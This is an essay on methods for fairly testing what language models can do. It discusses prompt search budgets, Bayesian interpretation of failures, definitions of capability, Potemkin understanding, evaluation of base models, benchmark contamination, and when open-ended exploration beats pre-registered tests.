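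Small models can still struggle with the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small open models on 500 prompts for each rule and number of examples. With two examples, both largely solved problems where the last letter moves forward. When the first letter moved backward, one, a Gemma model, got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. A plan should therefore set a pass mark for each rule, since an average could hide such a failure.

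### What agreement would have settled

Most objections in both disputes concern facts the parties could have checked, or conventions they could have chosen, before the test.

| Objection | Term agreed beforehand | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some river crossings are impossible. | A program solves every problem before the test. | Settled |
| The answer doesn't fit the token limit. | The plan calculates the longest answer and sets the limit above it. | Settled |
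| The model stopped writing early. | The prompt requires every move, and the log records why each answer ended. | Settled |
| The prompt asks for the shortest solution, but any solution passes. | The prompt states the scoring rule. | Settled |
| "p q r d" is also a reasonable answer. | The answer key lists the accepted rules. | Settled by convention |
| The altered alphabet tests counting. | A numbered alphabet serves as a control. | Mostly settled by the result |
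| A program is a solution too. | Lists and programs get separate verdicts. | Exposed |
| Carrying out a given algorithm isn't reasoning. | Each side writes down what a failure would mean. | Exposed |

The last disagreement is the sharpest, because both sides relied on the same observation. Models failed at long Tower of Hanoi solutions even when they were given the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models are limited in following logical steps, while Raju and Netrapalli thought it showed that the failure has nothing to do with reasoning, since the model no longer had to work anything out. Another Tower of Hanoi test wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the two sides differ over what "reasoning" covers.

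A protocol would have made the parties say which ability they meant. If the claim was about carrying out steps accurately, the list test was right and a program was irrelevant. If it was about discovering a method, the Tower of Hanoi was a poor choice because its solution is widely published. An unfamiliar puzzle with a short solution would have been better.

A skeptic could accept code in the letter problems and reject it in the Tower of Hanoi without contradiction. In the letter problems, code that only looks up positions leaves the model to find the pattern, which Webb, Holyoak and Lu claimed it could do. In the Tower of Hanoi, a program makes all the moves, and making the moves was what Apple tested.

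## What a result says about competence, and where protocols fail

A verdict on a bounded claim applies only to the model and conditions tested. A pass is good evidence that the model can solve that family of problems with the prompts and budgets used. It supports a broader claim only to the extent that the test problems resemble the other problems that claim covers. A failure counts more against an ability the more likely a model with that ability would have been to pass.

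### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose "capable" means that at least one prompt in the declared family would let the model solve 80% of the problems within the budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability in a similar way, as a chance of success above a threshold under a limited computing budget, so that a lucky guess doesn't count. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the model is capable, *s* the chance that a capable model passes the test, and *f* the chance that any other model passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of *H* after a failure is

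P(*H* | fail) = P(*H*)(1 − *s*) / [P(*H*)(1 − *s*) + (1 − P(*H*))(1 − *f*)].

For a pass, *s* and *f* replace 1 − *s* and 1 − *f*. All the inputs in the table are invented, including an *f* of 2%. The last four columns give the probability a reader should assign to *H* after seeing the result.

| Search for a prompt | *s* | Failure, starting from 50% | Failure, starting from 90% | Pass, starting from 50% | Pass, starting from 10% |
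|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 40% | 38% | 85% | 95% | 69% |
| 20 prompts | 80% | 17% | 65% | 98% | 82% |
| Long search by a skilled user | 95% | 5% | 31% | 98% | 84% |

A failure is much stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability if it comes after a larger search over prompts. An initially undecided reader should still give the model a 38% chance of being capable after one prompt fails, but only 5% after a large search fails. A larger search adds little to the evidence from a pass, because a pass on one prompt is already strong evidence.

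This holds only if the tester checks the winning prompt once, on new problems. If the tester ran all 20 prompts on the test problems and kept the best, an incapable model could pass up to 33% of the time. With *s* still at 80%, a pass would then raise the undecided reader's confidence that the model is capable to 71% instead of 98%.

A claimant who complains that another prompt would have worked is saying that *s*, the chance that the search finds a working prompt for a skill the model has, was low. The parties can estimate *s* by running the same kind of search on skills the model is known to have. If the search finds a working prompt for eight skills out of ten, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%. This estimate is probably too high, because known skills tend to be easy to elicit. Even so, a rough estimate is better than having each side assume a value that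 suits its case.

### What it means to have a capability

That example follows the common practice of calling a model capable of something if it does it reliably under some set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that this is too generous, because a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will give the right answer without doing the addition.

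They therefore say that a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call this "trying", without claiming that models have intentions. To test for it, one can check that replacing 23 with 24 changes the answer and that rewording "plus" as "the sum of" does not. The model that was told to output 57 fails the first check.

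In Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure, evaluators run many problems under several setups and apply a pre-registered test of whether the model is trying. They discard the outputs that fail and count the model as capable if it reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one setup. This gives them a principled reason to reject a prompt that contains the answer while accepting one tuned to a particular model. Harding and Sharadin think fair comparisons often need a different prompt for each model, since a shared prompt can handicap one of them.

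A claimant can abuse the discarding step. If a model gets 30 of 60 problems right and the claimant persuades the judge that 20 of the 30 errors were not real attempts, the score rises from 50% to 75%. The parties should apply the test for trying before anyone scores the answers, and report how many outputs it removed. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability when a model tries to solve only a narrow range of problems.

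Their last step has a problem because of the elicitation asymmetry. The step treats a model as incapable if no set of conditions works, but a tester can run only some of the possible sets.

Two people can also disagree about what a model can do because they mean different kinds of ability. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who has memorized every vase an auctioneer will show him and so always spots the forgeries. He can detect forgeries in that job but lacks the general ability to do so. Similarly, if a model has memorized a set of problems, a company that sells it as able to solve exactly those problems and a skeptic who denies that it reasons could both be right.

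Millière and Rathkopf describe two opposite mistakes: treating every failure as a missing ability, and dismissing a success because the model reached it differently from a person. They call the second mechanistic chauvinism. They argue that a model with a general method for addition is competent at addition even if no human adds that way, while a giant table of memorized sums is not. This suggests testing models on problems too large or unusual for any table to hold.

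Some failures have causes that a better prompt might not fix. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can repeat its internal computation before it writes. When asked what was too big in a sentence about fitting glow sticks into jars, it favored "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct "glow sticks" after more. In other experiments, small models had learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic but still failed on new problems because memorized answers interfered with it. Researchers found this by examining the models' internal workings, and a list of prompts would probably have missed it.

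### How much an isolated failure rules out

*Deflating Deflationism* argues that an isolated failure rarely rules out an ability that a model otherwise seems to have. It compares models with people, who readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this mistake that people can't check a fact. Early and smaller language models often made it too.

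The argument is convincing when a model fails a single odd question, but it weakens as failures accumulate across a family of problems. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It notes that a random slip, an ambiguous question or a parsing error could explain one failed item, and it diagnoses a weakness only from a pattern of failures across similar items.

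Even a consistent pattern can have more than one explanation. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested small open models on questions about characters in short stories. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B recognized a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted the character's behavior only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two options, so the model did much worse than guessing. It must have systematically preferred the wrong option, whereas a model with no information would have scored about 50%.

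Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behavior to 63.2%, and briefly training some of its weights on a related question and its answer raised it to 69.7%. But the same help can reveal one ability and obscure another. Giving the model the related question and answer as an example in the prompt raised its accuracy at predicting behavior to 66.0% and lowered its accuracy at judging the behavior from 26.2% to 14.0%.

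Saxena and colleagues conclude that the ordinary test understated what the model could achieve, but not that the model already had all the knowledge it needed. They add that the remaining errors show only the limits of the help they tried. Part of the task was to connect the two steps unprompted, and the reminder removed that part, so the result supports a claim about what the model can do when reminded.

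A drop in score after testers remove some help is ambiguous. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) points out that a model may fail without its external memory because it needs the memory to use an ability, even if the memory doesn't supply that ability. Comparing a harness with and without one component measures how much that component contributes to the score, but further tests are needed to establish what it contributes.

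### Correct definitions and incoherent answers

Good scores can also mislead about competence. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a poem in which the required words didn't rhyme, and then recognized the error.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" starts from how exams work for people. People misunderstand what a haiku is in only a few of the many conceivable ways, so a handful of well-chosen questions can detect all of their misunderstandings. The paper calls such a set of questions a keystone. A keystone made for people is a valid test for a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. If a model can be wrong in ways that no person would be, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still not understand the concept.

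To measure this, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. The models failed 40% of both the production and the editing tasks. They got about 28% of the judging questions wrong, which is reported as a 55% failure rate on a scale where guessing scores 100%.

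A second test measured whether each model's answers were consistent. The model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it as one or the other in a separate conversation. Across nine models, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

In a third test, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers. The grades were wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues describe this test as a lower bound on misunderstanding, but it isn't strictly one, because the models also had to write slightly wrong answers on purpose. A model that accidentally wrote a correct answer and then graded it as correct would count as misunderstanding the concept.

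*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorize definitions they can't apply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues tested no people. This is a serious gap, because their central claim is that no human would show this pattern. They did try a stricter keystone that also required several correct judgments of examples, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model with 95% accuracy would do that only 60% of the time.

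The reply still treats the results as some evidence that the models generalized poorly, which seems right. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are little evidence about current ones, but the lesson for protocols has held up better. If a claim is about understanding or using a concept, the registered problems should require the model to use it, because these models would easily have passed a test made only of definitions.

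### Base models and attempts at an answer

A wrong answer from a base model may not be an attempt at a right answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, point out that developers train these models only to continue text in a likely way. Good textbooks contain deliberate mistakes, so a likely continuation of a multiple-choice question might be "C", followed by an explanation of why C is wrong. A program that scores only the "C" would record an error in reasoning.

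A logic test illustrates the problem. From "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch", it follows that Sam made dinner. If the second statement is instead "Sam made dinner", it doesn't follow that Ann had lunch. A model could produce both conclusions without using logic, by choosing the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that came after it. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of each kind, and most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds this way.

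Chan and colleagues conclude that neither the valid conclusions nor the fallacies are evidence about reasoning. Their experiment is weaker than their argument because it included no instruction-trained models, so it can't show that the behavior is peculiar to base models, and people commit the same fallacy. A few models didn't fit the pattern, but Chan and colleagues found that those models' other outputs were also irrelevant or invalid and took this as further support. The test would have been more persuasive if they had specified in advance a result that would count against their view.

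The underlying concern is still sound. A skeptic trying to show that language models reason badly should test instruction-tuned models, as Chan and colleagues recommend, and not extend base-model results to them. Someone who has to test a base model can use matched valid and invalid problems and read each full continuation before scoring it. Worked examples may get the model to attempt the task, but it may copy only their format.

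Researchers can also read a base model's probabilities directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model that can't answer a false-belief test in the required format may still show the competence this way. But those probabilities measure how likely a continuation is, which is close to what a grammar test needs and much further from what a logic test needs, since fallacies are common in ordinary text.

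The concern also affects the dispute over reinforcement learning. If training makes a model attempt the task more often, its score will rise even if its reasoning doesn't improve, much as it did in Lyu's comparison of answer formats. A base model's successes are harder to dismiss, because Yue and colleagues found valid arguments behind most of the rare successes they read, and a long valid argument is unlikely to be a by-product of copying names.

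### Six ways a protocol can fail

When a model fails, the verdict should be that it failed under the registered prompts and search budget, which remains true even if someone later finds a better prompt. The claimant can register the new prompt for a retest on new problems, with a limit on the number of retests. If the model passes, the skeptic should accept that it had the ability. But once a result is public, thousands of people may search for a better prompt without logging their attempts. Nobody will know how much searching the successful prompt took, so it will provide little evidence about what an ordinary user could have achieved.

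A fixed plan can also prevent testers from acting on what they learn. Millière and Rathkopf describe research on model abilities as a cycle, in which discoveries about how a model works change researchers' ideas of which task to set. Staged plans help with discoveries that someone anticipated. When a discovery is unexpected, testers can finish the registered test and run a separate, clearly labeled exploratory one. Neither approach resolves the dispute if everyone realizes halfway through that the registered test is measuring the wrong thing. The plan can let both parties agree to cancel the verdict, but the party that is ahead will usually have a reason to refuse.

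A company may replace the model before the argument is over. The parties should run the old and new models on the same problems while both are available, unless they have a downloadable copy of the old one. Once the old model is gone, nobody can try a new prompt on it, so an unfair failure can't be corrected. The verdict doesn't automatically apply to the replacement. Harding and Sharadin treat even a fine-tuned version as a different model.

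Test problems can leak into training data, which was Marcus's objection to the public image prompts. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 scored 65% on published physics questions but 26% on newly generated ones. Leaks may not explain the whole gap, because the new questions may also have been harder. The best remedy is to use new problems and keep them secret until the test. Fodor doubts that this is enough, because a model can learn the form of the questions as well as the answers. He compares this with coaching for an IQ test, which raises the score but makes it a worse predictor of performance on other tasks. If a model was trained on one family of puzzles, a pass may therefore show that it can solve those puzzles, but it provides less evidence about the model's reasoning elsewhere.

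Either side can call the budget arbitrary, and in a sense it always is. Millière and Rathkopf define competence by what a system could do under ideal conditions, and no registered budget is ideal. Testing at a series of increasing budgets shows whether the result is still changing as the limit rises. The parties can also tie the limit to a purpose, such as what a user would pay for an answer. Neither approach settles the dispute if one side claims that the model could succeed "in principle" with unlimited computing.

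The hardest cases arise when the parties mean different things by "reasoning". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes one extreme view on which success on a cognitive task is enough to establish a cognitive ability, and another on which no amount of success is enough. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) defends part of the second view, arguing that very different systems can produce the same outputs, so outputs alone can't establish an ability in the human sense.

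Benchmark scores would do little to settle a related dispute, since both sides could accept every result and still disagree. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models can produce outputs indistinguishable from human judgments by a process that isn't judgment. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) replies that this difference comes largely from how the comparison is set up, because it includes people's bodies, societies and institutions but only the text generator of the artificial system.

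The best remedy is for each side to write down, before the test, what it will concede if the result goes against it. If a skeptic says that no score would change their mind, the parties know before running the test that they don't need it. They may still agree to test a claim about behavior, such as that the model can find a pattern without running code, or they can investigate how the model produces its answers. Yetman suggests asking whether a model has internal representations, meaning states that carry information about something and that the model uses in its behavior. Researchers can test this by altering such a state and checking whether the behavior changes to match. A matching change would count against the view that models only look up memorized patterns, but it wouldn't persuade a skeptic who thinks reasoning requires consciousness or a body.

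### When an open-ended search teaches more

A registered test is a poor way to find out what a new model can do, because someone has to think of an ability before writing a plan to test it. Harding and Sharadin argue that some abilities, including original mathematical discovery and writing beautiful poetry, may never have a suitable preset benchmark. For those, it makes more sense to let people explore the model and have experts judge what they find.

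Open-ended search is also better when one success settles the question and anyone can check it, as with a proof of an open problem. The same applies to harmful abilities. If even one prompt can get a model to give usable instructions for making a pathogen, a low average success rate does little to show that the model is safe. A developer who wants to rule out such an ability should keep searching with new methods, since attackers won't limit themselves to the registered ones.

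It can also be worth searching for failures, because a varied collection of them can suggest a cause. By looking for failures, Davis found that GPT-3 with the "yo be real" prompt also rejected odd but meaningful questions. A random sample of ordinary questions might have contained none of these.

Search is much less useful for estimating how often a model succeeds, comparing two models or supporting a claim that an ability is absent. Search and pre-registration work best in sequence. Researchers can look freely for a surprising success or failure, then register a test of whether it holds on problems they haven't seen. Harding and Sharadin suggest brief fine-tuning as another way to explore. If very little training brings out a skill, the model may well have had it already, and it is worth registering a search for a prompt that brings it out without training.
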